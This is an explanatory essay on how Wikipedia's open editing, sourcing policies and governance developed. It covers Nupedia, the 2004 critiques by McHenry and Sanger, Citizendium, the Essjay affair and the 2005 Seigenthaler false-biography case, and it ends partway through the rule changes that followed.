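# How Wikipedia became a reliable reference, and what its history suggests for machine-written knowledge

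## How an encyclopedia anyone can edit works

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and nearly anyone can change. Jimmy Wales, an internet entrepreneur, and Larry Sanger, a philosopher whom Wales had hired to run an earlier encyclopedia, launched it in English on 15 January 2001. By November 2026 it had editions in more than 300 languages, totaling over 68 million articles, and editors were making about 15 million changes a month. Critics in the 2000s often called it unreliable, but its reputation improved a good deal from the late 2010s. Automated programs now copy its pages in bulk to train language models, the AI systems that generate text for chatbots.

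Most of the evidence about how Wikipedia works, and how well, concerns the English edition. It had 7.27 million articles in November 2026, about a tenth of Wikipedia's total, and it draws nearly half of the traffic. Findings about it may not apply to other editions, because each has its own editors. *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Steinsson 2023), a political scientist's study of the English edition, notes that the Croatian edition has the same core rules but drastically different content.

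### From Nupedia to Wikipedia

The earlier encyclopedia, Nupedia, opened in March 2000. Wales wanted a free reference work that ordinary people could contribute to, and his web portal company, Bomis, paid for it. Sanger, the editor-in-chief, believed that no encyclopedia could be credible without expert oversight. He recruited an advisory board, mostly of professors with doctorates, which agreed on a seven-step process. An editor assigned each article and found a lead reviewer. The lead reviewer checked the article, then other reviewers did, and it went through two rounds of copyediting before final approval. Members of the public could write for Nupedia too, but Sanger concedes in his 2005 memoir, *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia*, that getting an article through was "pretty painful for most of them".

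The first article to pass all seven steps, on atonality in music, came out in June or July 2000. By late 2001 Nupedia had approved about 25 articles, and perhaps 150 drafts were in the queue.

Sanger had meanwhile proposed two or three simpler systems, and Wales had rejected each because it would have needed expensive programmers. On 2 January 2001 a friend, Ben Kovitz, told Sanger over dinner about the WikiWikiWeb, a site built by the programmer Ward Cunningham on which any visitor could start or rewrite a page. Setting up a wiki took hardly any programming. Sanger wrote a proposal that night or the next morning, and on 10 January a wiki went live as an annex to Nupedia, where the public would write drafts for the experts to review. A clear majority of the advisory board did not want to be involved with it. On 15 January Sanger and Wales relaunched it under its own name, Wikipedia.

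Sanger puts Wikipedia at roughly 600 articles by the end of that January, 1,300 in March and 3,900 in May. A *Wired* article he quotes gives 200 after a month and 18,000 after a year, while the historian Rosenzweig (2006) gives 1,000 in less than a month and 20,000 after a year in *Can History be Open Source?* By any of these counts, Wikipedia passed Nupedia's entire output within weeks.

Sanger disputes that Nupedia's failure showed openness to be better than expertise. He attributes the failure to a needlessly complicated process and then to neglect, since Bomis was running out of money and he was trying to run both projects at once. By then the board had come to support a two-step review like that of an academic journal, which he thinks would have yielded thousands of articles. The new process was never used, so his prediction can't be tested. But he is right that the two projects are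 hard to compare, because Wikipedia benefited from Nupedia's community. About 2,000 people were on Nupedia's announcement list when Wikipedia began, and several of Wikipedia's most useful early contributors came from there, already knowing what an encyclopedia article should look like.

### The life of an edit

Nupedia's reviewers checked an article before the public could read it. On Wikipedia the checking comes afterwards, if it comes at all.

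Suppose a reader sees that an article says a bridge opened in 1931, but believes it opened in 1932. The reader clicks "edit", changes the year, adds a footnote to an old newspaper report, types a short explanation (the edit summary) and saves. The new version immediately replaces the old one for everyone. Wikipedia calls anyone who makes such a change an editor, with or without an account. But administrators have closed some frequently vandalised or bitterly disputed pages to newcomers, and on the English edition an account must be at least four days old and have made at least ten edits before it can create a new article.

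Wikipedia's software keeps every past version of an article in a public edit history, which shows the date of each change, a summary of it, and the account or network address that made it. Anyone can compare two versions side by side or revert the article, which means restoring an earlier version. Vandalizing an article and undoing the damage both take seconds.

Somebody has to notice the new date first. Editors with accounts can keep a watchlist, a personal list of pages whose latest changes the software shows them. The edit now appears on the watchlist of everyone who follows the bridge's page, which may be many people for a famous bridge and nobody for a small one.

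If no one objects, the change stands. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit has "presumed consensus until it is disputed or reverted", so silence counts as agreement, even from people who never saw the edit. A second editor may instead improve the edit, changing "1932" to "May 1932", or revert it, explaining in the summary that the newspaper was reporting a planned opening, not an actual one. The first editor should then look for wording that meets the objection and, if that fails, start a discussion on the article's talk page, where editors argue about the article's contents. If the two keep reverting each other, they are edit warring, and an administrator can block them for it even if they explained themselves politely every time.

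On the talk page, editors should argue about sources, such as what the newspaper printed and whether a history of the city's bridges has something better. Whoever wants to add or restore material has to show that a source supports it. Two editors who can't agree can ask a third for an opinion, or take bigger disputes to a wider forum. If nobody reaches agreement, the article normally goes back to how it stood before the disputed change. Editors treat contentious statements about living people more strictly, and often remove them when a discussion ends in deadlock, whether the proposal was to add, change or remove them.

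### The three content policies

Wikipedia's editors cannot tell whether the person who changed a date is an expert or a schoolchild. The site's three core content policies address this by basing trust on published sources rather than on who made the edit.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check material against a reliable published source. Quotations need a citation beside them, and so does anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Even an editor who is certain of a fact must wait until a reliable source has published it before adding it.

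Wikipedia's no original research policy bars facts and conclusions that published sources do not already state. It also bars combining two sourced facts to imply a third. The policy's example uses the facts that the United Nations exists to keep the peace and that there have been 160 wars since its creation. Joining them with "but" makes the UN look like a failure, while writing that there have been "only 160 wars" makes it look like a success. Neither sentence is allowed unless a reliable source has drawn that conclusion. Rosenzweig explains that the rule exists because a crowd of volunteers has no means of assessing a claim whose only support is that the person making it discovered it. The rule puts specialists at a disadvantage because they cannot use their unpublished knowledge, and Nupedia had already lost its Classics editor over the same rule.

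Under the third policy, neutral point of view, articles should represent the significant published views on a subject fairly and in proportion to their support in reliable sources. This principle, called due weight, applies regardless of how many editors hold a view. Wikipedia adopted the idea of neutrality from Nupedia, and in an early version of the policy, contributors were advised to attribute a controversial opinion to whoever held it and not to assert it as fact. According to Steinsson, most disputes on the site are about this policy, and editors' interpretation of it has shifted considerably over the years.

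### Who decides

Wikipedia makes decisions by consensus, but the meaning of the word has changed there. Sanger recalls that in the first months, a rule had consensus if most people followed it, many defended it and virtually nobody opposed it. After about nine months, the project had so many contributors that every rule was opposed by someone. Today editors judge arguments by Wikipedia's policies, and consensus requires neither unanimity nor a majority. Under the consensus policy, a good argument from a minority should prevail over a poor one from a majority. In a later essay, *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, Sanger objects that consensus used to mean agreeing on how to represent competing positions fairly, never adopting one of them.

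This arrangement is somewhat circular, because editors judge arguments by policy and, according to Wikipedia's policies and guidelines, also decide by consensus what counts as policy. Two rules limit this circularity. A few editors on one page cannot overrule what the wider community has agreed, and editors cannot agree to set neutrality aside, though they can argue about what it requires.

The English edition has about 815 administrators, experienced editors who can block accounts, protect pages from editing and delete pages. Other editors choose them, usually with at least three-quarters in favour. Above them is the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that makes binding rulings on editors' conduct when other procedures have failed. Wales created it in December 2003, handing over part of the power he had held as the site's owner. Both the administrators and the committee deal mainly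 with behaviour, as Steinsson notes, and tend to penalise the most combative people on a page. It is not their job to decide what an article should say.

The Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit funded mainly by readers' donations, has hosted Wikipedia since 2003. It has legal control of the site, and its decisions override any consensus among editors. But volunteers write the articles, so no office can simply rule on a fact, such as whether a bridge opened in 1932.

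The English edition had 55.7 million registered accounts in November 2026, but only a little over 30,000 editors make more than five edits a month, down from a peak of around 50,000 in 2007. Some 3,000 make more than a hundred. Steinsson gives nearly 140,000 active editors for May 2021, which evidently includes occasional contributors. There are more than 200 articles for each of the 30,000 regular editors to look after.

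### Reliability, trust and checkability

Arguments about Wikipedia's quality tend to mix up reliability, trust and checkability. Reliability is how often a source's statements are true, and trust is how far readers believe them. Checkability is whether a reader who doubts a particular statement can trace it back to the evidence.

Reliability, public trust and ease of checking vary independently. Editors may cite a document held only in a museum's special collection, and it may be reliable even though hardly any reader will ever check it. Many people trust Wikipedia, but its verifiability policy forbids editors to use its articles as sources for other articles. A statement can also be easy to check but false. The policy once carried the slogan "verifiability, not truth", and *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay by Wikipedia editors, says that errors have got into articles because a reliable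 source had printed them first.

The number of articles Nupedia produced is a small example of this. People usually give the figure as 24, and a journalist asked the Wikipedia scholar Joseph Reagle where it came from. *How many articles did Nupedia have?!?* (Reagle, 2011) reports that an archived list showed 27 articles. Three were shorter versions of others, so 24 is correct if one is counting topics. Reagle had used the number in his own book, citing Wikipedia, whose article cited a 2004 piece in *Forbes*. But the figure depended on a count that an editor, Michael Snow, had posted on the talk page. Reagle calls that count original research, which is perhaps too strict, since the policy allows routine arithmetic.

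The number was right, and people were right to believe it, but the footnote had little to do with its accuracy or with why it deserved their trust. Even Wales, whom readers might have trusted more than any footnote, told *Wired* that Nupedia had 12 articles after eighteen months, when by Sanger's count it had just over 20. A sceptical reader who followed Wikipedia's citation would have reached *Forbes*, while the actual count was on the talk page, which the article could not cite.

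## The critics of 2004: a test of one article and a call for expert authority

In November 2004 the English Wikipedia had about 382,000 articles and was getting favorable press coverage. On November 15, Robert McHenry, a former editor-in-chief of the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, attacked it in an essay on Tech Central Station, a free-market website. *Broadsheets and blogs debate over Wikipedia* (2005), in Wikipedia's own volunteer-written newspaper, the Signpost, called his essay probably the most extensive critique published until then. Larry Sanger, who had left Wikipedia in 2002, published his own essay on New Year's Eve.

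McHenry thought Wikipedia's method could not reliably produce accurate articles. Sanger thought it largely worked but worried that librarians, teachers and academics would never believe it.

### McHenry's test

McHenry (2004) began *The Faith-Based Encyclopedia* by admitting that no one can assess a whole encyclopedia thoroughly. Professional reviewers make do with some statistics and a short list of topics. McHenry examined only one article, the biography of Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary.

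McHenry picked the article on Alexander Hamilton because historians disagree about the year of Hamilton's birth. Hamilton let people understand that he was born in 1757, and McHenry reported that most contemporary biographers preferred that year. The National Constitution Center's *Happy birthday Alexander Hamilton but what year were you born* explains that the case for 1755 rests on a probate hearing in 1768, after the death of Hamilton's mother, at which a relative testified that the boy was 13. McHenry thought a reference work should at least mention the problem, even if it did not choose the correct year. That was a sensible standard, since the AHA Society, a group devoted to Hamilton, now reports evidence for a birth year earlier than both 1755 and 1757.

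On 4 November 2004 the Wikipedia article gave Hamilton's birth year as 1755 without comment, but the ages it gave for him later in the text implied that he was born in 1757. It also gave two different years for his departure from the Treasury. McHenry found spelling and grammar mistakes throughout, and sentences whose writers did not seem to understand the subject. He wrote that the article would earn a C at best as a high school paper.

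McHenry then opened the edit history. Editors had changed the article more than 150 times, sometimes to vandalise it or to clean up after vandals. The original version put Hamilton's birth in 1757 and gave the same date both times it mentioned his resignation. Later editors had changed the birth year but not the ages, and one resignation date but not the other. McHenry also thought the earlier versions were better written, and he said the article had been "edited into mediocrity".

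This is the best part of the essay because it shows how the damage happened. An editor can change a single number in a long article without reading the rest. Someone who corrects the year a bridge opened may not notice that another paragraph describes its fiftieth anniversary.

### What one article can support

McHenry reduced Wikipedia's method to three steps:

1. Anyone can submit an article, whatever they know about the topic, and Wikipedia will publish it.
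2. Anyone can edit that article, and the change will stand until somebody changes it again.
3. Some unspecified, "quasi-Darwinian" process will make the work of the most expert contributors survive, until the article settles at the highest degree of accuracy.

He presented steps 1 and 2 as plain description and step 3 as something Wikipedians had to take on faith. He cited the decline of the Hamilton article as evidence against step 3. In a later piece quoted by Outside the Beltway's *Wikipedia*, he added that one reason to expect such declines is that people who are wrong about a topic are no less confident than people who are right. He concluded that even a good article would always be open to the next uninformed editor.

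The Hamilton article does show that 150 edits can leave a page worse than it was, which is enough to refute the idea that articles improve more or less steadily as people work on them. It can't quite refute step 3, because a believer can always answer that the article had not settled yet. This was part of McHenry's complaint, and he was right to raise it. He asked how long an article needed to become a "polished, presentable masterpiece", as Wikipedia's editing policy put it, and nobody could tell him.

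But it isn't clear that Wikipedia had promised step 3. In the passages McHenry quoted, Wikipedians wrote that rough drafts "can evolve" into polished articles, that errors are "usually corrected quickly" and that "overall accuracy" was improving. These are claims about what is possible, usual or true on average, and one article out of 382,000 is very little evidence for or against any of them. McHenry also didn't look up Hamilton in *Britannica* or any other encyclopedia, so his test could not show that Wikipedia was worse than the alternatives.

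The computer scientist Ed Felten had already made a milder prediction. According to the library and technology writer Walt Crawford (2005), in *Wikipedia and Worth [Revisited]*, Felten expected an article's quality to take a "random walk" around some plateau, which might be higher or lower than a traditional encyclopedia's. The history of the Hamilton article fits this prediction at least as well as it fits permanent decline.

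Aaron Krowne replied much more angrily in *The FUD-based Encyclopedia*, published in Free Software Magazine. (FUD, short for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", is a programmers' term for scaremongering about free software.) He objected that McHenry had judged a million articles, across all languages, by a single one, and had deliberately picked a hard case. He was right about the sample size, but his complaint about the choice is weaker than it looks. A disputed birth year may explain why the article failed to mention the dispute, but not why it gave two resignation dates or had bad grammar. Hamilton is also famous, so if errors disappear because many people read a page, his should have been better than most.

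Krowne also tried to specify the process that McHenry said nobody had specified. Suppose a project receives *p* good contributions and *n* bad ones. Undoing a bad contribution takes work, so Krowne proposed that the project succeeds when *p* > *a* × *n*, where *a* is greater than 2. Without measuring any of this, he guessed that *a* is about 10, because volunteers lose heart if they spend much of their time on repairs, and he was willing to bet that many projects received 100 or 1,000 good contributions for every bad one.

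More usefully, he distinguished an article's coverage from its coherence. On his account, coverage hardly ever falls, but coherence drops slightly with each addition because people add facts without much thought for how they fit. It recovers in larger steps, when someone is annoyed enough to rewrite the article. The contradictions that McHenry found are to be expected just before a rewrite, but also when no rewrite is coming, and one can't tell which from a single article.

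When the journalist Garrett Graff checked the article on 18 November, three days after the essay appeared, editors had already fixed the errors (Graff, 2004, *Wild World of Wikis*). The New Atlantis, an American journal, also reported a prompt correction. This does not vindicate Wikipedia, because naming an error in public is a good way to get it fixed, as *Seven Wikipedia Fallacies* (2006) points out. Editors had left these errors in place until a former head of *Britannica* listed them in a widely read essay, so their speed afterwards is evidence of how they respond to embarrassment. To learn what happens to errors that nobody publicises, people had to plant some and wait to see whether editors fixed them.

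McHenry ended by comparing Wikipedia's reader to a visitor to a public restroom, who can't know who has used the facilities before him. Krowne replied that McHenry had just spent several paragraphs finding out exactly that from the edit history, and that anyone wanting to do the same for *Britannica* would have to collect its old editions. Krowne was right that readers could see every change to the Hamilton article, but the edit history identified editors only by account name or network address, so readers couldn't tell whether a historian or a twelve-year-old had made a change.

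### Sanger's complaint

Sanger published *Why Wikipedia Must Jettison Its Anti-Elitism* on Kuro5hin, a discussion site about technology and culture, where it drew nearly 400 comments within a month. He mentioned McHenry's essay but declined to discuss it. He argued that many librarians, teachers and academics did not regard Wikipedia as reliable enough, because they knew that anybody could write for it and that no one reviewed the results in the traditional way. He was not arguing that it was in fact unreliable, and he accused it of bias only later. He largely agreed that Wikipedia worked, but thought that saying so would not reassure them.

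Sanger had some evidence from his own search for an academic job, during which he felt he had to explain his views on Wikipedia's credibility to possible employers. Crawford collected similar testimony from that winter. Karen Schneider, whose Librarians' Index to the Internet recommended websites to the public, would not link to Wikipedia articles because they changed too easily and her staff had no time to keep rechecking them. One commenter on Kuro5hin wanted a section reviewed by academics so that he could cite it in his essays without a teacher questioning the source. These anecdotes come from people who had chosen to join an argument, but Sanger had claimed only that many people had such doubts, which is hard to dispute.

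Sanger kept perception and quality less separate than he said he would. Under the heading of credibility, he argued that Wikipedia's coverage of specialised subjects was very uneven. Articles were good where one or two knowledgeable people had written them and others had left them alone, but elsewhere they were amateurish or missing. He told readers to compare its philosophy articles with the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. This complaint was about reliability and close to McHenry's, but Sanger did not work through an example.

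His other complaint was that nasty behaviour drove away polite and well-informed contributors, including him. The Arbitration Committee could remove the most disruptive people, but he said plenty of nastiness never reached it. Jason Scott, a historian of computing, had reported a similar experience four days after McHenry's essay. Scott thought Wikipedia had few people who supplied content and a great many who adjusted it, so the suppliers had to become full-time defenders of what they had written.

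Sanger traced both problems to what he called anti-elitism, meaning that editors gave expertise no special respect and tolerated people who snubbed it. An expert who edited a controversial article had to defend her edits on the talk page against people who knew less than she did. If she complained, others either shouted her down or politely asked her to work with the people she was complaining about. Experts without much patience therefore stayed away. Sanger argued that a community that valued experts would have invited academics long before to manage a vetted selection of articles, and would have put up with less disruption so that experts would stay.

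The argument is more convincing about credibility than about rudeness. A website can ban rude users without deferring to experts, and Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee was already banning them. Experts can also be rude.

Sanger wanted Wikipedia to make deference to expertise official policy and to add a light review process that would produce a set of approved articles. Anyone would still be able to edit the main site. He did not expect Wales to agree, and he predicted that academics would eventually start a fork, a copy of the project under new management.

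He also considered the reply that Wikipedia would earn a reputation for reliability once people had studied it and grown used to it. He found this hard to dispute or support, because public opinion is so unpredictable. Wikipedia never adopted his policy, and its reputation improved anyway, but the improvement took more than a decade, and nobody in 2004 had good reason to count on it.

### Shirky's reply

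Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University and wrote about the social effects of the internet, answered Sanger on 3 January 2005 on the group weblog Many-to-Many. He conceded that Sanger was partly right, but thought Sanger gave Wikipedia too little credit for trying to deal with the problems he described. Shirky was not surprised that librarians, teachers and academics disliked Wikipedia. In the passage that Boing Boing reprinted, he argued that their professions depend on privilege, which Wikipedia does without. He thought academics would be happy only if Wikipedia adopted their usual system of filtering material before publishing it. He considered that system broken, and thought adopting it would break Wikipedia too.

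Crawford thought Shirky had "lost it". The researcher danah boyd, a colleague on the same weblog, gave a better answer the next day. According to Downes, in *Academia and Wikipedia*, boyd held that many academics feared Wikipedia because people misunderstood what it was, not just because it threatened their privileges. Wikipedia looked like an authority on a vast range of topics, including many that only one person had written about. The entry on social networks, boyd's own subject, was weak.

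Shirky then made a different argument in a further post, which Boing Boing (2005) quoted. New media, he wrote, succeed by being better at what old media do badly, even though they are worse at what old media do well. Audiophiles had dismissed the MP3 format because it did not improve the sound, and had missed that people would accept moderate quality in exchange for lower cost and easier distribution. Wikipedia already had an article on the previous week's Indian Ocean tsunami, while *Britannica* had nothing on it.

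Shirky predicted very well what people would use, but he didn't answer Sanger, who had already granted that people consult sources they don't trust. Shirky's argument also works much better for the tsunami article than for the one on Alexander Hamilton. A flawed article is worth having when there is no other, but readers who wanted Hamilton's dates could find them elsewhere.

Shirky did make one practical suggestion, a script he wrote to display the number of edits, the number of editors, and the dates of the first and latest edits beneath an article's title. It would have met boyd's objection about articles with a single author. It would also have shown readers that the Hamilton article had more than 150 edits, which they might well have taken for a good sign.

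His claim about filtering mattered more, because someone could test it. Sanger expected his approved articles to attract the experts whom Wikipedia had put off, but if Shirky was right, they would ruin an open encyclopedia.

### Citizendium

Sanger ran the test himself with Citizendium, short for "the citizens' compendium of everything", which he announced in October 2006 and opened to the public in March 2007 after a pilot. He had first planned to start with a copy of Wikipedia and improve it. According to Clarke, an Australian consultant who described the plan in autumn 2006, the main difference from Wikipedia was to be a body of editors (Citizendium's term for recognised experts) who took responsibility for approving articles. Contributors had to give their real names, and officials called constables would enforce the rules. Citizendium promised "gentle expert oversight" on its website,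 as quoted by Edge (2007).

Citizendium still let members of the public write about whatever they liked. When an article seemed ready, one or more editors with professional expertise in the subject could certify it as accurate and balanced. Drafts were public from the start, unlike Nupedia's. In this respect Citizendium was a fair trial of Sanger's 2004 recommendation, which combined open contribution with a layer of approved articles.

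By 22 July 2007 Citizendium had 31 approved articles. The Signpost's *Citizendium analysis* (2007) found that 17 were wholly original. Five acknowledged that they contained Wikipedia text, and another five derived from Wikipedia articles without saying so, or had until recently. For the remaining four, the main authors had released similar text to both sites.

That autumn Citizendium had over 3,200 articles, three times as many as at the end of the pilot. In *The Citizendium one year on*, Sanger expected growth to accelerate and make the project ever harder to ignore. In May 2008, The Signpost's *Update on Citizendium* reported more than 6,500 articles, of which 65 were approved.

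| | Period | Articles | Approved by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nupedia | March 2000 to late 2001 | about 25, plus perhaps 150 drafts | about 25 |
| Wikipedia | January 2001 to January 2002 | 18,000 to 20,000 | none |
| Citizendium | October 2006 to May 2008 | over 6,500 | 65 |

Citizendium's experts approved more than twice as many articles as Nupedia's had in a similar time, so the lighter process was an improvement, but it was still slow. In the nine and a half months before May 2008, they approved 34 articles, while contributors started about 4,000. Ninety-nine percent of articles had no expert's approval, and their readers had little more assurance than readers of Wikipedia.

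The acceleration never happened. Sanger stepped down as editor-in-chief in 2010, and although the site was still running in 2026, it never became a serious rival to Wikipedia.

Shirky had forecast this early on. The Institute for the Future of the Book's *a fork in the road II* summarises his view that an expert is a "social fact", meaning that people learn to defer to a professor through universities, degrees and journals. He expected Citizendium to have trouble getting anyone to defer to its experts, because it used the credentials without having the institutions. Some of what followed fits this. Martin Cohen, who edited Citizendium's philosophy section, took a list of grievances to the press, and Times Higher Education reported the quarrel in *Wikipedia founder's scholarly web venture plays host to a war of words*. Expert status evidently did not prevent the kind of fighting that Sanger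 had hoped it would.

The real-name rule also caused problems. *Lessons from Citizendium*, a set of slides on what Wikipedians might learn from the project, describes registration requirements so strict that applicants could not use a free email address. One constable had seen valuable potential contributors give up, yet he was confident that he could get his cat through the vetting.

Citizendium's record does not prove that expert oversight makes an encyclopedia worse. The counts measure output, not accuracy, and the approved articles may have been excellent. Citizendium also opened when Wikipedia was nearly six years old and already had most of the readers, so people who wanted an audience had a strong reason to write for Wikipedia instead. And because Sanger introduced real names and expert approval together, it is impossible to tell which put people off. Shirky got the result right, but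 the late start would explain it about as well as his theory does. The project does count against Sanger's belief that experts were staying away from Wikipedia mainly because of how it treated them, since he built a site that treated them better and it still attracted far too few.

### The professor who wasn't

While Sanger was setting up Citizendium, one of Wikipedia's most trusted editors was called Essjay, who described himself on the site as a professor of religion. Other editors had made him an administrator, and he later joined the Arbitration Committee. *The New Yorker* mentioned his professorship in an article about Wikipedia in July 2006, without knowing his real name.

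In January 2007 Wikia, a company Wales had co-founded, hired him, and he revealed on his profile there that he was Ryan Jordan, aged 24. He had no advanced degree and had never taught. Wales defended him at first, saying that people on Wikipedia often use pseudonyms. It then emerged that Jordan had used the invented credentials to win arguments with other editors. In a dispute about Catholic practice, for example, he had vouched for *Catholicism for Dummies* as a book he often assigned to his students. In March Wales asked him to give up his positions, and he left.

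Sanger's supporters could find a good deal of support in the affair, since Citizendium's real-name rule would have made it harder for Jordan to keep up the pretence for two years. But the affair fits badly with Sanger's claim that Wikipedia had no respect for expertise. Jordan invented a professorship because he expected it to impress people, and at least some of the time it did. Wikipedia's editors sometimes deferred to credentials they had no way to check, which is worse than having neither deference nor checks.

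Two solutions remained, and Wales proposed the one closer to Sanger's. Editors who claimed credentials should prove them, though no one would have to claim any. The proposal didn't get enough support to become policy. Among its opponents was Florence Devouard, who chaired the Wikimedia Foundation. She argued that what mattered was the quality of the content, and that the way to improve it was to make editors cite their sources.

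Her argument follows from the three content policies, which rest on sources rather than on who is editing. Checking degrees would therefore not improve an article whose editors were following the rules, and it might encourage people to use their titles to win arguments. Somebody would also have had to examine and store documents from volunteers around the world, many of whom use pseudonyms because they don't want strangers or governments to know what they write about. Citizendium's experience at the time was showing that such demands can deter many people and guarantee little.

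Jordan had found a gap in this reasoning. Citing sources doesn't remove the need for judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a source is any good and how much weight to give it. He asked other editors to take his word for the quality of a book, rather than for a fact about Catholicism, and a real professor of religion would have been worth listening to on that question. Wikipedia's answer was to have editors argue about the sources too, in public and under its policies. This protects articles from false experts, but it also makes real ones argue their case like everybody else, which Sanger had objected to in the first place.

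### Lanier and Keen

Two other critics of these years were less concerned with error. One was the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who published the essay "Digital Maoism" in May 2006. He accepted that large groups can do certain limited tasks well, but objected to treating the group as an author. The value of the internet, he wrote, lies in the people it connects, and those who start to believe that the internet itself has something to say are "devaluing those people". His complaint was new because it could apply even to an encyclopedia with no mistakes.

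Lanier also attributed to wiki enthusiasts a "core belief" that the process corrects problems bit by bit, which is McHenry's third step. Reagle reports the replies in *Encyclopedic Anxiety*. Wales denied that he or any prominent Wikipedian believed this, and insisted that individuals write Wikipedia using their own judgement. His denial is less convincing because Wikipedia's own list of frequently asked questions had described its overall accuracy as "improving all the time" eighteen months earlier. Yochai Benkler, a law professor who studied online cooperation, answered that Wikipedia was not faceless, because most participants kept a lasting identity, even if not under their real names. Within two months, *The New Yorker* featured Essjay, whose lasting identity gave other editors a long record of work to judge him by but no sign that he wasn't a professor.

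Andrew Keen, a 1990s internet entrepreneur who had turned against the web, made a cruder criticism of Wikipedia's quality. In *The Cult of the Amateur* (2007), he compared its contributors to an infinite number of monkeys. His more original charge was that the internet was "killing our culture", in the words of the book's subtitle, because amateurs who worked for nothing would drive out professionals who had to be paid. Wales had predicted something similar with more relish, saying, according to The New Atlantis, that *Britannica* would be "crushed out of existence within five years". *Britannica* survived, though it stopped printing in 2012. If Keen's fear came true more widely, Wikipedia would suffer too, since its editors may write only what someone else has already published, and much of that comes from people paid to find things out.

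## The false biography of John Seigenthaler, 2005

In 2005 Wikipedia carried a false article about a living man, John Seigenthaler. The contradictory dates McHenry had found in Alexander Hamilton's biography could mislead readers, but this article could also hurt its subject. Seigenthaler had worked for Robert Kennedy in the early 1960s, edited the Nashville newspaper *The Tennessean*, run the editorial page of *USA Today* and founded the First Amendment Center. His career left him better placed to complain than most people with a Wikipedia article.

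### Four months on the site

On 26 May 2005 someone without an account created an article of a few sentences about Seigenthaler. It correctly described him as a former assistant to Robert Kennedy, but then claimed that people had briefly thought him directly involved in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, adding that "Nothing was ever proven." Seigenthaler had in fact been a pallbearer at Robert Kennedy's funeral. The article also falsely claimed that he had lived in the Soviet Union from 1971 to 1984.

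Three days later an editor corrected the spelling of "early" and changed nothing else. The Signpost's *Retired journalist complains about false biography* describes what happened next. On 23 September someone replaced the text with a proper biography and called the previous entry "bogus" in the edit summary. The new text came from the First Amendment Center's website, so another editor rewrote it the next day to avoid infringing copyright. The false version was still in the edit history, where anyone could read it. Seigenthaler contacted Wales, and in early October Essjay, the supposed professor, deleted the old versions.

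Seigenthaler told the story in *USA Today* on 29 November, in *A false Wikipedia 'biography'*. He wrote that the text had appeared under his name for 132 days, which counts up to its removal from the edit history on 5 October. (The Signpost dates that removal to 7 October.) The article itself showed the false text for 120 days.

Seigenthaler knew the author's network address but not his name. Daniel Brandt, an activist who ran a website criticising Wikipedia, traced the address to a delivery company in Nashville. According to Page, in *Author apologizes for fake Wikipedia biography*, he sent the company a phony business inquiry so that the reply would confirm what he had found. On 9 December Brian Chase, a manager at the company, brought Seigenthaler a letter of apology. Chase had meant the article as a joke on a co-worker and had taken Wikipedia for "some sort of 'gag' encyclopedia". He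 lost his job over it, but Seigenthaler persuaded the company to take him back.

### Why nobody noticed

Few other Wikipedia pages linked to the article. The Signpost found links from the articles on Robert Kennedy and the Freedom Riders, and from a page listing people called John Seigenthaler. The article on *The Tennessean* mentioned him without a link. But Wales said that no other article linked to the page, according to a CNET report quoted in *Wikipedia to Restrict Creation of Articles*, a post by cine on the technology site Slashdot. Wikipedia regularly purged its traffic logs, so nobody knows how many people read the false version.

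The Hamilton article had deteriorated over more than 150 edits, while Seigenthaler's was edited only once in almost four months. That edit is the most troubling detail of the case, because it corrected a misspelled word in the sentence just before the accusation. Perhaps the editor was looking for common misspellings and didn't read further.

Wales had recently said on television that volunteers corrected mistakes within minutes, and Seigenthaler replied that his experience refuted this. His experience shows that they don't always do so. Errors on busy pages may well disappear in minutes while errors on pages with few readers last for months, so a fast average correction time doesn't help the people those less-read pages describe.

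Other websites made the damage harder to undo. Reference.com and Answers.com copied Wikipedia's text automatically, without checking it, and both displayed the false biography for three weeks after Wikipedia removed it. Orlowski (2005) wrote in *Who owns your Wikipedia bio?*, a hostile piece in The Register, that dozens of sites reused Wikipedia's content, and he blamed spammers for most of them. Seigenthaler's mother had compared gossip to the feathers from a torn pillow, which nobody can gather up again, and he thought the comparison fitted Wikipedia.

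### What the law offered him

Seigenthaler could not sue Wikipedia for libel. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of what somebody else posts there. A newspaper that prints a libellous letter can be liable along with the letter's writer, but when an editor puts the same words on Wikipedia, only the editor is liable.

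Seigenthaler needed to identify the editor to sue them by name. The editor's IP address belonged to a customer of the internet provider BellSouth, which would not identify the customer without a subpoena. To get a subpoena, Seigenthaler would have had to file a suit against an unknown "John or Jane Doe", and he chose not to. Winning would have punished one prankster but left Wikipedia's procedures unchanged.

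Seigenthaler's column blamed Congress for protecting "volunteer vandals", but he told Page he was afraid that the affair would lead to government regulation of the internet. The host had no legal duty, and Wikipedia's best-known victim was wary of creating one, so any remedy had to come from Wikipedia's own rules.

Wikipedia tightened those rules several times over the next thirteen years. Only the first change was plainly a direct response to Seigenthaler.

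| Change on the English Wikipedia | Date | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with accounts can create articles | 5 December 2005 | Seigenthaler's column |
| Semi-protection of pages | December 2005 | Vandalism in general |
| Policy on biographies of living persons | Begun December 2005, policy from July 2006 | Brandt's complaint about his own article, then the Seigenthaler case |
| Deletion of unsourced biographies | 2010 | A backlog of about 50,000 |
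| Review of edits before most readers see them | Trial in 2010, readopted in 2012 | Continuing vandalism of biographies |
| Only accounts with four days and ten edits can create articles | Trial in 2017–18, permanent from April 2018 | The volume of bad new pages |

### Limits on creating pages

Six days after the column appeared, Wales announced the first change, which he called an experiment. People without accounts could no longer create articles, though they could still edit existing ones and start talk pages, as Snow and Ta bu shi da yu (2005) explain in *Article creation restricted to logged-in editors*. If they tried to create an article, they were shown a message explaining the restriction and directing them to a page for requests. Wales mainly wanted to reduce the work of the volunteers who checked new pages. Unregistered users produced most of the offensive or pointless ones, and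 with fewer of those, the volunteers had a better chance of catching the next false biography. Wales admitted that vandals could register and that Wikipedia would lose some good articles.

Registering required no proof of identity, and it hid an editor's network address from the public. Brandt had found Chase through his network address, so if Chase had registered first, he might never have been caught. Seigenthaler had complained that the author was untraceable, and the new rule made authors harder to trace.

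Tim Starling, a developer, suggested barring unregistered users only from creating "orphans", pages that no other article links to. Many poor articles were orphans, but the Seigenthaler article wasn't, so this rule would not have prevented it.

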